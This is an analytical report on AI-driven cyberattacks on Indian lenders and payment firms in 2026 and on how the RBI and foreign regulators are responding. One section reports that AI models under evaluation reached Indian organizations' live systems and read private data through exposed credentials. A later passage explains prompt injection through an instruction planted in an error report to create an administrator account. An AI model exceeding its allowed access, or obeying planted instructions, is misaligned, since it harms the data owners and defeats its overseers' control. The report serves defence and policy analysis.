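Deccan Chronicle's *Cert-In* (2026) reports that the targets of the Crafty Falcon attacks included digital lending platforms, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges as well as non-bank lenders. Its headline calls Crafty Falcon a "gang", which may be premature. The name refers to a set of similar attacks, which CERT-In could group together without knowing whether one gang was behind them.

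Many of the attacks started in the victims' own test systems, the copies that software teams usually keep for trying out changes. These copies tend to have weaker security because they aren't supposed to hold anything valuable. Business Standard reports that attackers found copies exposed to the internet and used shared passwords, tokens and network connections to get from there into the real systems. IANS's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026) adds that attackers used modified mobile apps to start payments and sent traffic through trusted outside services to get past security controls.

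This may explain the repeat attacks. Suppose a lender discovers a theft and replaces its API key, but copies the new key to the test server. If the intruder still has access to that server, they can quickly steal the new key too. In November, CERT-In was still receiving reports of successful attacks, some from firms that had received its restricted warnings and tried to fix the problem.

### I4C's two alerts

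In early November, the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre (I4C), part of the Ministry of Home Affairs, issued a joint alert with CERT-In about the thefts (Ranjan, 2026, *MHA’s I4C warns banks, fintech firms of AI-powered cyberattacks and machine-speed fraud*). The agencies reported that criminals were using AI agents to break in and move money out through payment systems, and that single cases involved tens of millions of rupees. Possible entry points included customer complaint pages.

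According to the alert, the money goes through mule accounts and moves on quickly by IMPS or by NEFT, another system for transfers between banks. The attackers then delete transaction records from the victim's systems. This can't erase the bank's own record of the payments, but it can destroy the evidence of how the attackers got in and whether they used AI.

I4C's December alert is more tentative. It warned that attackers "may be able to initiate large volumes of unauthorised financial transactions within seconds", according to The New Indian Express' *AI agents raise alarm over country's banking security* (2026). Officials in the article also described what AI agents could "potentially" enable. The November alert is better evidence because it describes cases the agencies had seen. The December alert mainly describes a capability, so it would be a mistake to count it as a report of new thefts.

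### Was AI involved?

AI was very likely used in the campaign as a whole. CERT-In based its October findings partly on its own forensic analysis, and by November it could name four tools, which is hard to do without having found traces of them. It also has access to victims' systems that journalists lack. But it hasn't published the underlying evidence, and both victims and the agency can benefit from calling an attack AI-driven, since the victim looks less careless and the agency's warning gets more attention.

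The case is much weaker for the ICICI-linked theft. The theft fits CERT-In's description of the method and happened at the right time. But Reuters reported it and the 9 October advisory side by side without connecting them, and the account of the police complaint doesn't mention AI.

The number of transfers is weak evidence that the thieves used AI. A thief with a working key can send 700 payments with a short program that repeats one request with different account numbers, and programmers have been able to write such programs for decades. If the theft lasted the full 48 hours, the 700 transfers averaged only about 15 an hour. VK Venture's 57 transfers in 94 minutes averaged one every 99 seconds, which a patient person could manage by hand. If AI mattered in these thefts, it was probably earlier, in finding the exposed server and working out how to get from there to the key.

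To show this, investigators would need records from that earlier stage. The best evidence would be the attacker's server, with the instructions typed to the model and the model's replies. That is how researchers learned what the French-speaking hacker in Europe had told his agent to do. AI companies could also check their records for an account that sent matching requests, but this would not work if the attacker ran an open model on a private machine.

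Without those, investigators could look at the victim's logs. An AI tool that gets an error message may rewrite its attack within seconds and try again, hundreds of times, adapting to each error. A human works more slowly, and an ordinary scanning program mostly runs through a fixed list. Fast retries adapted to each error would be decent evidence of AI, but not of how much a person was directing it.

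No published evidence shows an autonomous agent choosing VK Venture or either of the two Mumbai lenders as a victim and taking the money on its own. IANS reports that the tools could run large parts of an attack with minimal human intervention, but that does not establish that they did so in these thefts.

### Agents under test in India

In another set of Indian cases, agents did act beyond their instructions, and these cases matter more for Malhotra's remark than the thefts do. In the same advisory of 15 October, CERT-In said AI developers had told it of models that reached the live systems of Indian organizations during research and evaluation. The models had read business records, including personal data and confidential material, using credentials the organizations had left exposed, and none of the organizations had noticed.

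This comes closer to "AI agents running in test mode" than anything reported from the foreign banks, and it comes from the Indian government. It also includes reading private data, which an official could reasonably call stealing. But CERT-In's account of these disclosures mentions only "Indian organizations" and doesn't give their industries, so it doesn't establish that any of them was a bank. Malhotra was also talking about banks abroad.

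### Did the governor speak before or after?

It is not possible to tell whether the governor knew of either theft when he made his remark, because its exact date in October is unknown. If he made it at the conclave on 3 October or the press conference on 7 October, he spoke before the ICICI-linked theft happened. VK Venture had already found its losses by then, but he might not have heard of a theft that size at a payments firm.

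If he spoke later in the month, he probably knew more than the public did. CERT-In had warned the industry on 9 October, and the SBI leak was public by the 21st, but Reuters did not report the ICICI-linked theft until the 30th.

CERT-In's advisory of 15 October makes a later date somewhat more plausible than the foreign cases alone would, because its title refers to "Agents under Evaluation" and the governor's staff would probably have shown it to him. But if he had just read that such agents had got into Indian organizations, it would be odd for him to mention only banks abroad, unless he was trying not to alarm Indian depositors. These two considerations roughly cancel out.

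## What has the RBI told banks to do, and are they doing it?

Between April and October 2026 the RBI told banks to patch faster, limit who and what can access their systems, check their suppliers, and keep records good enough for an investigator to use. The larger banks seem to be doing much of this. Many smaller lenders probably aren't, mostly because they can't find the staff. The RBI doesn't seem to have published compliance figures.

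### From Mythos to the June deadline

The RBI grew more concerned about AI attacks in the spring because of Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software flaws. According to the newsletter All About Fintech, Mythos found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A later version, Mythos 5, caused one of the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July.

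RBI officials discussed the model with the US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England. Tech Observer's *RBI consults global regulators over Anthropic Claude Mythos risks*, which relies on a Reuters story, reported that the RBI had worried in a preliminary assessment that attackers would find and exploit flaws faster than banks could patch them. The RBI depended on foreign regulators for information because Anthropic had given only a few American organizations access to the model. The talks also let the RBI hear privately about banks abroad, though no evidence links them to Malhotra's remark.

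In April the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, urged banks to secure their IT systems and report suspicious incidents promptly (Outlook Business). On 26 April CERT-In warned that the most capable AI models could find vulnerabilities, write exploits and run multi-stage attacks with little human help (Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns*). The RBI sent banks its own advisory the next day.

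The RBI doesn't seem to have published that advisory, "AI-Accelerated Cyber Threats and Related Safeguards". The fullest public account is *RBI advisory on AI-ACT&RS* (2026), a clause-by-clause summary by KPMG, a consulting firm that sells help with complying. Half of the advisory covers defence against attackers who use AI, and the other half covers banks' own use of AI.

According to KPMG, the RBI sent the advisory to commercial banks, including small finance banks and payments banks, on 27 April and to non-bank payment operators on 1 June. KPMG doesn't mention non-bank lenders. All About Fintech wrote that the advisory applied to every regulated entity, but KPMG is more likely to be right because it gives dates and categories. If so, the RBI had not sent its main warning about AI attacks to non-bank lenders, the kind of firm that thieves robbed in October.

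The recipients had to compare their defences with the advisory and send the RBI a plan, with dates, for closing any gaps. Their boards had to approve the gap assessments, and the deadline was 30 June, according to Outlook Business. That gave banks about nine weeks and payment operators 29 days, if the same deadline applied to them.

Board approval makes it hard for directors to claim later that they weren't told about a weakness. But a bank can file an excellent gap assessment and still miss the deadlines in its plan.

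Around the same time, the RBI met with banks about their safeguards for AI systems, AI agents and models bought from other companies. Bankers said the RBI was trying to understand what lenders were doing and gave no immediate orders, according to The Mainstream's *RBI reviews AI cyber risks with banks amid rising security concerns*.

### The binding rules of 31 July

In July the RBI issued legally binding Directions on cybersecurity. *Commercial Banks* (2026), the version that covers most of the banking system, has 233 paragraphs. It took effect immediately and replaced the RBI's earlier cybersecurity and IT rules for the banks it covers.

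Non-bank lenders, small finance banks, payments banks and urban co-operative banks got their own versions of the security rules, according to the law firm King Stubb & Kasiva's *Cybersecurity, Technology Risk, Resilience and Assurance Framework, July 31, 2026* (2026). So the lenders robbed in October were already bound by these rules, even if they had never received the AI advisory.

The Directions for commercial banks, as issued in July, don't mention AI. This is a limited concern, because attackers' agents mostly exploit old weaknesses, and Britain's NCSC thinks good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. A bigger concern is that the RBI set specific timeframes for most recurring tasks, but not for patching.

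| Task | How soon or how often |
|---|---|
| Report a cyber incident to the RBI | Within six hours of detecting it |
| Scan critical and customer-facing systems for vulnerabilities | At least every six months |
| Run a penetration test on those systems | At least every 12 months |
| Rehearse moving critical systems to the backup site | At least every six months |
| Tell two oversight committees which test findings remain open | At least every quarter |
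| Install a security patch | "Expeditiously" |
| Run a red-team exercise (a simulated attack) | Optional |

### Patching and testing

Each bank writes its own patching policy, which must include a faster procedure for critical flaws that attackers are already exploiting. It must weigh the harm a patch could do to its business against the harm of not installing it, and be able to undo a patch that fails. Senior officers must review any exceptions.

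The RBI's instruction sets no deadline in days, so a bank whose policy allows 30 days for patching can take 30 days and argue that it complied. An RBI inspector who thinks the bank is slow has to argue about what "expeditiously" means. KPMG's summary of the April advisory mentions "accelerated" patching of critical and exposed systems, also without a figure. There is a reasonable case for leaving out a number, because a seven-day limit would have been far too slow for the PHP flaws in October, when attempts to exploit them came before the patch, and possibly too fast for a decades-old core system.

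Fast patching works against attackers who study a new patch to learn what it fixes. It does nothing against someone with a stolen password.

According to KPMG, the April advisory also requires up-to-date software bills of materials, which list the components of each program. These lists save time in an emergency. In October, website operators spent hours working out whether they used PHP at all. A bank with a complete list could have looked it up in minutes.

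Vulnerability scans and penetration tests find flaws before an attacker does if they happen often enough. If a flaw becomes exploitable at a random moment between two six-monthly scans, the next scan is three months away on average. Banks must also test software after changing it, so the long delays mostly affect code that hasn't changed, such as the code that contained the PHP flaws.

A red-team exercise tests a bank's staff as well as its software. The team pursues an attacker's goal, such as sending a false payment instruction, and the bank learns whether anyone notices. This seems the most useful way to prepare for thefts like those in October, in which the payment systems may have worked as designed. Under the July Directions a bank "may" run such exercises, but KPMG lists them among the requirements of the April advisory.

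### Monitoring and access

A commercial bank must run a security operations centre that watches its systems day and night. Its staff collect records from across the network, look for odd behaviour such as a change in someone's login pattern, and set up decoy servers to attract intruders. The centre is the main defence against a thief who has already logged in with a valid password. It needs full staffing at weekends and on holidays because attackers often choose those days.

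The rules on access are meant to make a stolen password less useful. Staff may access only what their work requires, and nobody may have administrator rights on an ordinary office computer without a specific, temporary reason. Administrators of critical systems must also log in with a second proof of identity, such as a code or a physical key.

Asking for a second proof of identity works for people but not for most API keys, because no employee is there to type in a code when a lender's software sends a payment instruction. The thieves who stole from the two Mumbai lenders most likely used a stolen API key, and extra login checks for staff wouldn't have stopped them from using it. Those checks might have made the key harder to steal, if the thieves reached it through an administrator's account.

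KPMG reports a stricter approach for AI agents. A bank must treat an agent with access to its systems as a "privileged non-human identity", which means the agent gets its own account and the bank supervises it as closely as it would a senior administrator. The account should have only the permissions the task needs, and the agent should need approval for certain steps. The bank should also log everything the agent does and review its access regularly.

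Suppose a bank uses an agent to diagnose faults by reading error reports. An attacker could plant an instruction in one of those reports to create a new administrator account. This is prompt injection, one of the AI-specific threats in KPMG's summary. An agent with full permissions might create the account, but an agent that can only read reports can't, even if it tries to follow the instruction.

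This control doesn't apply to the agents that customers send into their own accounts, because the bank doesn't choose them or set their permissions.

### Networks and suppliers

Under the July Directions, a bank must separate its development, test and live systems. It must also protect the edge of its network with several layers of defence, block unknown devices, and regularly check the points where its network joins those of partners and suppliers. These measures slow an intruder who has reached one computer and is trying to get to a more valuable one.

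If banks and lenders did this well, they would disrupt attacks that start in test systems, as Crafty Falcon's did. But separating two networks does little good if the same credentials work on both, as they did at some of the victims.

The Directions also forbid manual changes to data while it passes between critical applications. This stops a dishonest clerk from editing an account number on its way from the loan system to the payment system, but it doesn't help if the number was already false. Business Standard's *AI risks, Reserve Bank of India nudge spur a cybersecurity talent rush* (2026) reported cases in which fraudsters had changed the recipient's details inside the loan system, where even a perfectly secure link to the payment system would send the money to the wrong person.

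A bank remains accountable for security when it hires someone else to run a system. Its contract with a technology supplier must let the bank audit the supplier and the RBI inspect it. For critical programs, the bank must get the source code or arrange for a third party to hold a copy. Companies that run shared cash machine systems must meet 24 further controls, starting with changing default passwords.

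These rules should make it harder for attackers to reach a bank through a careless supplier, but some of them depend on paperwork. For instance, a bank must get written confirmation that a program is free of known vulnerabilities. The supplier can sign this honestly in March, and an AI model may find a serious flaw in April. The confirmation has to be renewed only when the supplier significantly changes the software.

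### Logs that an investigator can use

The RBI requires banks to keep logs that record who did what, when and from where, in enough detail to serve as evidence. Banks must also have forensic investigators on standby. These investigators examine computers and records after an intrusion to establish what happened, in a way that would hold up in court.

A bank needs logs to tell what an intruder took and whether the intruder has left. It has to keep them where an intruder can't reach them, because attackers in the autumn thefts deleted transaction records from their victims' systems.

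The Directions for commercial banks don't specify how long to keep logs, but CERT-In recommends at least 180 days. More detailed instructions may follow. The Reserve Bank of India's *Annual Report* (2026), dated 29 May, described baseline requirements on "Digital Forensic Readiness" as close to final, and the RBI planned to issue them by March 2027. The RBI's next order made these requirements more urgent.

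### Compromised until cleared

On 19 October, ten days after the theft from the Mumbai lenders, the RBI sent a new advisory to banks, payment operators, other regulated entities and their outside service providers. The Economic Times said it had reviewed the document. According to EconoTimes' summary of the newspaper's story, *RBI Advisory Calls for Forensic Clearance After Credential Exposure, Report Says* (2026), a firm that finds its credentials exposed or confirms an intrusion must assume that its technology environment is compromised until forensic investigators clear it.

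A firm that finds a leaked password would ordinarily change it, look for damage and carry on if it saw none. Now it has to assume that someone has used the password until an investigation shows otherwise.

The rule applies even if nobody has seen an intruder. For example, a programmer at a lender might accidentally include a payment API key in code on a public website, and a colleague might notice eight months later. Replacing the key takes minutes, but someone may already have used it to get in and created another way in that still works after the key is replaced. This is a realistic worry because CERT-In has reported repeat attacks.

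A forensic review of that lender would probably go something like this:

1. Investigators copy the disks and memory of the affected machines before anyone cleans them, because cleaning destroys evidence.
2. They establish when the key became public and which systems it could open.
3. They go through the logs for every use of the key since that date, looking for unfamiliar addresses, new accounts and bulk copying of data.
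4. If they find a suspicious use, they follow it to the next machine and repeat the process there.
5. The lender rebuilds every machine the intruder touched and replaces all the credentials stored on it, and the investigators check that no other way in remains.

If the lender in this example had followed CERT-In's minimum and kept logs for 180 days, it would be unable to complete the third step. The key was public for about 243 days, so the logs would not cover the first 63. Investigators could still search the machines for traces of an intruder, but they couldn't rule out that someone had used the key. The safest course would be to rebuild everything the key could open.

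The rest of the advisory is about preventing such exposures. Firms must search their code, settings and cloud storage for exposed credentials, then replace and remove them. They must take administrators' control panels off the public internet and require more than a password to log in to them. They must also list all their APIs, shut down the unused and test ones, and watch for sudden bursts of automated requests. These steps closely match the methods CERT-In described that month.

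Firms must report incidents to the RBI within a set period, which the Economic Times did not specify. The July Directions already required commercial banks to report them within six hours.

### What the October rule costs

The burden depends mainly on how much of a bank counts as the "environment". One API key might give access to a single service, while an administrator's password might give access to hundreds of machines. EconoTimes mentions no duty to switch off a compromised system, so a bank can presumably keep running it with extra checks. A large bank would have little choice with its core system, because shutting it down would leave millions of customers unable to make payments.

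A small lender might decide to stop its automatic payouts until the review is over. Suppose, using made-up but plausible figures, that it lends 100 million rupees a day at 24% annual interest and the review takes ten days. It would delay a billion rupees of loans by an average of five and a half days and lose about 3.6 million rupees in interest. That is less than a twentieth of the 78 million rupees that thieves took from Spandana Sphoorty. The pause would also cost the lender the investigators' fees, and some borrowers would go elsewhere.

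Firms may have more trouble finding investigators than paying them. The RBI has told every firm it regulates to search for exposed credentials, and a thorough search usually finds some. If hundreds of firms find them in the same few months, they will all need forensic reviews at once. Firms that have to wait could spend weeks with systems officially classed as compromised.

Firms also now have an incentive not to look for stray keys, because they must declare any they find and then face an expensive review. An employee who finds a key in an old file may be tempted to delete it quietly.

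The rule still seems right for any credential that can be used to move money or open customer records, because incomplete repairs have led to repeat thefts. It is harder to justify for a minor password that a few colleagues could see for an hour. The rule would be easier to follow, and so perhaps safer, if the depth of the review depended on what the credential could open and how long it was exposed. The RBI's text may already include such a scale, but it doesn't appear in the press accounts.

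### Can Indian banks use the strongest models?

In the spring, the payments corporation NPCI and a small group of banks tried to get early access to Mythos to find unknown flaws in India's payment systems before Anthropic released the model more widely. Tech Observer described two obstacles: Anthropic was restricting access, and the model ran on servers in the United States, while Indian rules from 2018 require payment companies to store transaction data only in India.

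The storage rule is probably a smaller obstacle than it sounds, because a model can look for flaws using the bank's code and a test copy of its systems filled with invented customers. The rule would be a bigger obstacle if the bank wanted the model to monitor live payments or investigate a real intrusion, since that work involves records of customers' transactions. Sending code abroad carries a separate risk, because the code shows how the bank's systems fit together. Outlook Business reported that firms were weighing this risk.

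By early June, Anthropic had extended Mythos to more than 15 additional countries, including India, through selected companies and financial institutions. But details of who would take part were still pending, according to Free Press Journal's *RBI Says It is Prepared for Cybersecurity Threats from Mythos AI*. Deputy Governor Swaminathan said the RBI would work out how to use Mythos with the government and other regulators "once this opportunity opens up". It is still not publicly clear whether any Indian bank uses the model.

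The attackers in South Korea and Latin America used models that anyone could buy or download. Indian banks without Mythos can use the same models to look for flaws in their own code. An open model running on a bank's own servers in India would also avoid the storage problem, though it would probably find fewer flaws than Mythos.

The RBI appears to want companies to use AI to defend against AI-led attacks. A senior executive at a payments firm told Business Standard in November that the regulator was asking companies whether they could do this. That firm and others like it may find running a model easier than dealing with its results. If a model flags 500 possible flaws at a company with two security engineers, the engineers still have to check each one, fix the real ones and test the fixes.

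### "Fully prepared"

On 5 June Swaminathan said the RBI was fully prepared for conventional and AI-related cyber threats. He was talking about the RBI itself, which can have its advisories and inspectors ready even if the banks it supervises are unprepared. The gap assessments were not due for another 25 days, so he could not yet have had a complete picture of the banks' readiness.

A few weeks later, the RBI published a survey of 43 institutions in its June Financial Stability Report. Many of them were still in the early stages of preparing for AI-specific threats, according to *AI Cyber Attacks Identified as Major Threat to Indian Banking System* (2026), a summary by the news aggregator ThreatCluster. The institutions regarded AI-enabled attacks as their biggest cyber risk over the next 12 months.

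The survey also contains the best public evidence for Malhotra's claim that banks are closing weaknesses. Outlook Business reported that institutions had robust practices for scanning and penetration testing critical systems, and had improved at reporting serious incidents to their boards and regulators. They were weaker at training employees and at forensic preparation. The weakness in forensic preparation is a problem for the October rule, which relies on forensic reviews.

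The survey results call for some caution because the institutions were answering their own supervisor and had a reason to present themselves well. The 43 institutions are also a small share of a sector that has hundreds of non-bank lenders alone.

In October, a consultant who works with top banks told Reuters that banks were slow to implement directives the RBI had already issued, and that this was why the regulator was now pushing harder (VCCircle). The consultant may be biased, since consultants earn money from slow implementation. But two other people confirmed that the RBI had been asking banks for proof of compliance and for details of how they were preparing for AI. The RBI had also told banks to test their APIs for weaknesses. In June, bankers had described the RBI's questions as fact-finding.

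The thefts alone could explain the change of tone, since any supervisor would ask for proof after a month like that. Still, if the June plans had convinced the RBI that banks were on schedule, it would have needed less new evidence in October.

Swaminathan's tone also seems to have changed. In Mumbai on 15 October, he called on financial institutions to assess how quickly they could detect problems and recover from them. Eight days later, in Chennai, he said that resilience deserved attention alongside credit and market risks and was not a matter for the technology department alone (EconoTimes' *RBI Deputy Governor Urges Banks to Strengthen Technology Resilience* (2026)). These remarks are general, but they suggest that banks still had work to do.

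The RBI doesn't seem to have published how many institutions met the June deadline, how many gaps they found or how many they have closed. There is also no public sign that it has fined anyone for breaking the July Directions or ignoring the AI advisories, although it did punish Kotak Mahindra Bank for poor IT in 2024.

According to the RBI's annual report, banks and other financial institutions reported 293 card, internet and digital payment frauds of at least 100,000 rupees in the year to March 2026, down from 13,332 a year earlier. The 98% fall is probably due more to a change in what institutions report than to better security. The 293 cases involved 290 million rupees in total, and the theft from Central Bank of India in October took nearly half that amount in three days.

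Malhotra's claim is therefore probably true in the limited sense that large banks are finding and fixing flaws, but they may not be fixing them faster than attackers can exploit them. The RBI could help to show whether they are. The July Directions suggest that banks measure "patch latency", the time between a patch's release and its installation. If the RBI collected that figure from every bank and published the median twice a year, outsiders could see whether it was falling.

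### Too few people

Under the July Directions, a commercial bank's chief information security officer must have technical expertise and an adequately staffed office. The officer may not report to the head of IT or have business targets, since either could pressure the officer to tolerate a risk. The payments executive told Business Standard that the RBI now asks during routine audits whether a firm has such an officer at all. This suggests that some firms don't have one.

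A senior banker told Business Standard that India doesn't have enough experienced security chiefs for the hundreds of banks and non-bank lenders that need one, and that the few available may not want to work for a small firm. The newspaper also cited recruitment at State Bank of India, which is offering up to 16 million rupees a year for a chief AI officer. But the six jobs listed are in AI, data and analytics, not security, so they are better evidence that small lenders will struggle to compete on pay than that the largest bank is strengthening its defences.

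Keeping one analyst on monitoring duty day and night takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and staff take holidays and sick leave. A bank that wants two analysts on duty at all times needs about ten, plus specialists to investigate what they find, which could be more people than a small bank has in its whole IT department.

The RBI lets banks hire an outside company to do the monitoring. According to Outlook Money, the June survey found that institutions depended heavily on outside vendors for cybersecurity, which can itself create a risk. One good monitoring company can protect 50 small banks better than they could protect themselves, but an intruder who broke into that company might be able to see into all 50.

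Hackers see smaller lenders, non-bank lenders and their suppliers as "softer targets", a person aware of the regulator's thinking told Reuters. This undermines some of the progress large banks have made. ICICI may well have excellent security, but its server received payment instructions that appeared to come from two customers, and money left their accounts.

The RBI has made lighter rules for some of the smallest institutions. Its *Urban Co-operative Banks* (2026) sets requirements by level, starting with a basic set. This is sensible, since a co-operative with three branches can't run a security centre, but it leaves some of the banks that are easiest to attack with the lightest requirements.

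Inspections don't yet reach all the small firms either. In its annual report, the RBI said it planned to extend its IT examinations to more urban co-operative banks and non-bank lenders during the year to March 2027, and to map the cyber risks of the larger non-bank lenders. Meanwhile, the banks that connect to these firms are left to do much of the checking. A bank can refuse to connect to a lender with poor security, but it loses the lender's business, possibly to a bank that is less strict.

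## How do other financial authorities judge the risk?

Most judge the risk much as Malhotra does. Since the summer of 2026, the heads of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) and the European Central Bank (ECB) have called AI-assisted cyberattacks an immediate concern for finance. Supervisors in several countries want banks to patch faster and prepare to recover from a serious break-in. The authorities agree less on what AI developers should have to do, who should get the strongest models, and whether existing rules are enough.

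### How high they rank it

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions, including India, but it can't give banks orders. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, who also heads the Bank of England, focused on AI in a letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors published on 31 August. This was a departure from his two previous letters, according to Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system*.

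Seers, for Reuters, reported that Bailey considered AI's effect on cyber risk the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system. But in the press release from the FSB (2026), the phrase comes in a paragraph about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. An earlier paragraph deals with government debt, private credit and investors who borrow to buy shares. A law firm's summary of the letter, Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026), also uses the phrase only in its passage on AI. Bailey may have meant only that cyberattacks are the most pressing of the risks frontier AI poses to finance. If so, Malhotra went further in October when he called cyber risk "the most significant" for central bankers.

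Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, holds a view closer to Malhotra's. On 20 November she said that cyber threats, made worse by increasingly sophisticated AI agents, may be the biggest immediate challenge for finance, according to a Reuters story in Folha de S.Paulo, *Lagarde, do BCE, diz que ameaças cibernéticas ampliadas pela IA são sua principal preocupação* (2026).

The other authorities are calmer. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) listed the growing cyber risk from frontier AI alongside high asset prices, government debt and private credit. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand (RBNZ) judged in November that New Zealand's financial system was resilient. Its main concern about AI was the speed of attacks, but it also worried about a failure at a technology company that several banks use.

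The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises 961 banks, which hold about two-thirds of the country's bank assets (OCC, 2026). According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the OCC used its spring risk report to describe state-backed hackers and organized criminals as a persistent threat, and said tensions over the Middle East had increased it. The OCC also discussed AI both as a tool that attackers use and as one that could help banks defend themselves.

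### What evidence they have

The evidence comes mostly from tests of AI models, not from thefts at banks. The FSB's press release, the ECB's July letter to banks and the British authorities' May statement mention no actual AI attack on a bank. This is partly because all three came out before the South Korean break-ins became public. By the time Bailey wrote, developers had disclosed that models had broken into real companies during tests, but the FSB's release doesn't mention that either.

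British authorities made the strongest claim about what models can do. In their joint statement, the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury judged that current models exceed "what a skilled practitioner could achieve", and work faster and more cheaply. Bailey explained some of the reasoning in the Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, a British member of parliament. He cited the AI Security Institute's tests and argued that models have become better at long software tasks. These tasks require a model to write code, use tools and recover from its own mistakes, which are skills a hacker also needs to find and exploit a flaw. This is a good argument about ability, but it doesn't show how often criminals succeed against a bank whose staff are watching for attacks.

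The RBNZ relied partly on FSI Paper 28, a September study by the Bank for International Settlements of AI cyber threats and policy responses. News Wire's *Reserve Bank warns AI is speeding up cyber-attacks on NZ banks* (2026) quotes the paper's finding that the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation has shrunk "from weeks to minutes". Minutes is probably the extreme case, since one skilled team took up to a day to build a working exploit when the PHP flaws became public in October. The paper also cites CrowdStrike's figure that AI-enabled attacks rose 89% in 2025, but CrowdStrike sells protection against attacks, and "AI-enabled" can cover anything from an autonomous break-in to a well-written scam email.

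The RBNZ also had some reassuring real-world evidence. It reviewed the systems that move money between banks and found that recent incidents "remained within expected levels" and hadn't worried its supervisors. New Zealand is a small country, and a few normal months there are weak evidence about the risk in India or South Korea. But few of the other authorities have published anything comparable.

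Two stress tests also offer some comfort. The ECB tested 109 banks against a simulated major cyberattack in 2024, and Lagarde said this June that they had since fixed most of the weaknesses it found, according to 信報財經新聞's *拉加德警告AI對金融穩定構成巨大風險*. That test predates models like Mythos. New Zealand and Australia jointly tested New Zealand's four largest banks against a 6% fall in GDP, an oil price shock, falling property prices and a cyber event. The banks could keep lending, but a bank with plenty of capital can still be unable to make a payment if its computers are down.

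The authorities' agreement is also weaker evidence of the risk than the number of their warnings suggests. Bailey speaks for both the FSB and the Bank of England. Lagarde leads the ECB and also chairs the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which issued its own warning in July. The authorities read each other's papers and rely on many of the same tests, so if those tests overstate what criminals can do, most of the authorities will be wrong.

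### What they ask of banks

The ECB has published the most detailed demands. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), dated 7 July, the head of its supervisory board told the chief executives of the euro area's largest banks to submit an action plan by 31 October. The RBI made a similar demand in April but gave banks 64 days, compared with the ECB's 116.

Buch wanted banks to start with systems exposed to the internet, then speed up patching, monitor their systems more closely and check their suppliers. Over the longer term, she wanted them to replace obsolete systems and practise recovering from attacks that are fast or hit a shared cloud service. She advised them to assume that attackers will get through the outer defences. She also suggested that banks consider whether their lending decisions reflect the new risks, presumably because borrowers that are vulnerable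 to hackers are less likely to repay.

To offset its demands on banks, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on IT risk from September to February 2027 and offered to consider adjusting inspections case by case. AFME, a trade body for large banks, had welcomed the idea of such relief in *Frontier AI* (2026), a letter sent in May, because it would free staff to fix urgent flaws. The RBI doesn't seem to have offered anything similar. It replaced its cybersecurity rules in July and demanded proof of compliance in October, so the same few specialists at an Indian bank may have had to patch systems and document the patches at the same time.

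In November, the European Banking Authority, which drafts common rules for EU banks, recommended stronger defences and recovery planning, according to EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026). The British joint statement makes mostly the same points as Buch's letter, and adds that firms should consider whether they have suitable insurance.

American regulators have pressed banks less hard in public. In its spring report, the OCC observed that banks with multifactor login and prompt patching will be better placed, but it did not order banks to adopt these measures. A federal law, the Bank Service Company Act, does let the OCC examine some of the companies that provide services to banks. The RBI instead requires banks to include in their contracts a right for the RBI to inspect suppliers.

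US regulators are also worried about their own security. In July the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC announced that examiners would take extra precautions with banks' most sensitive material, such as reading it at the bank without copying it to government computers (OCC's *Agencies Issue Joint Statement on Handling of Highly Sensitive Information*, 2026). If someone steals confidential supervisory information from the agencies, they will tell the affected banks within 72 hours of finding out, unless legal restrictions prevent it (Federal Reserve, 2026). The OCC told Congress in 2025 that hackers had got into its own email system. The RBI should probably take similar care, because since June it has been collecting documents in which Indian banks list the gaps in their defences, and these would be very useful to an attacker.

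| Measure | Who has publicly asked for it |
|---|---|
| Faster patching | RBI, ECB, British authorities; OCC encourages it |
| Closer checks on suppliers | RBI, ECB, British authorities |
| Preparation to recover from a severe attack | FSB, RBI, ECB, British authorities, RBNZ |
| AI tools for defence | ECB and British authorities, as an option; OCC encourages them |
| A dated plan sent to the supervisor | RBI, ECB |
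| Forensic clearance after credentials leak | RBI |
| Safeguards on the release of AI models | FSB |

The measures at the top of the table are uncontroversial because banks should already have been taking them. The RBI's forensic rule is unusually strict. Only the last row is mainly about AI companies.

### How an attack on one firm could hurt many

The IMF and the FSB are more concerned about an attack that spreads than about a theft from one bank, which affects only that bank and its customers. An attack could spread in three main ways.

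An attack could spread through a shared supplier, as happened on a modest scale in July 2024, when ransomware hit C-Edge Technologies, which runs systems for small Indian banks. The payments corporation NPCI cut the company off to protect everyone else, and about 300 banks lost access to retail payments until the next day. Even a bank that had patched all its own systems could have been cut off. Accidents at a shared supplier can also disrupt many firms. The FSB's *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world* describes a Google Cloud failure in London that disrupted card payments, transfers and cash withdrawals at Revolut, a digital bank, and affected several other firms.

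The severe version, in which attackers break into a major supplier and destroy data at many large banks at once, has not happened yet. ABA Banking Journal's *FSB chair urges financial institutions, tech providers to prepare for AI risks* (2026) quotes Bailey, who had this kind of event in mind, urging firms to be able to restore systems from "bare metal", which means reinstalling everything on empty machines. Normally a bank copies its backup onto a working system, but that doesn't help if the intruder has tampered with the system. Rebuilding from nothing is slow, and if 50 banks need to do it in the same week, they will compete for the same engineers.

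Banks' use of AI could also make them dependent on the same few suppliers. Nearly nine in ten of the euro area's largest banks already use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). If most of them rent it from three or four companies, a break-in or outage at one company could affect many banks at once.

The effects of an attack could also spread through payments. Suppose a large bank expects to receive 50 billion rupees from other banks during a day and to pay them the same amount. At ten in the morning, hackers disable the part of its system that sends payments, but it can still receive them. Other banks keep paying it, and by early afternoon it holds 25 billion rupees that they expected to receive. Some of them no longer have enough to make their own payments, so they delay them, and banks that were never attacked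 start running short of money.

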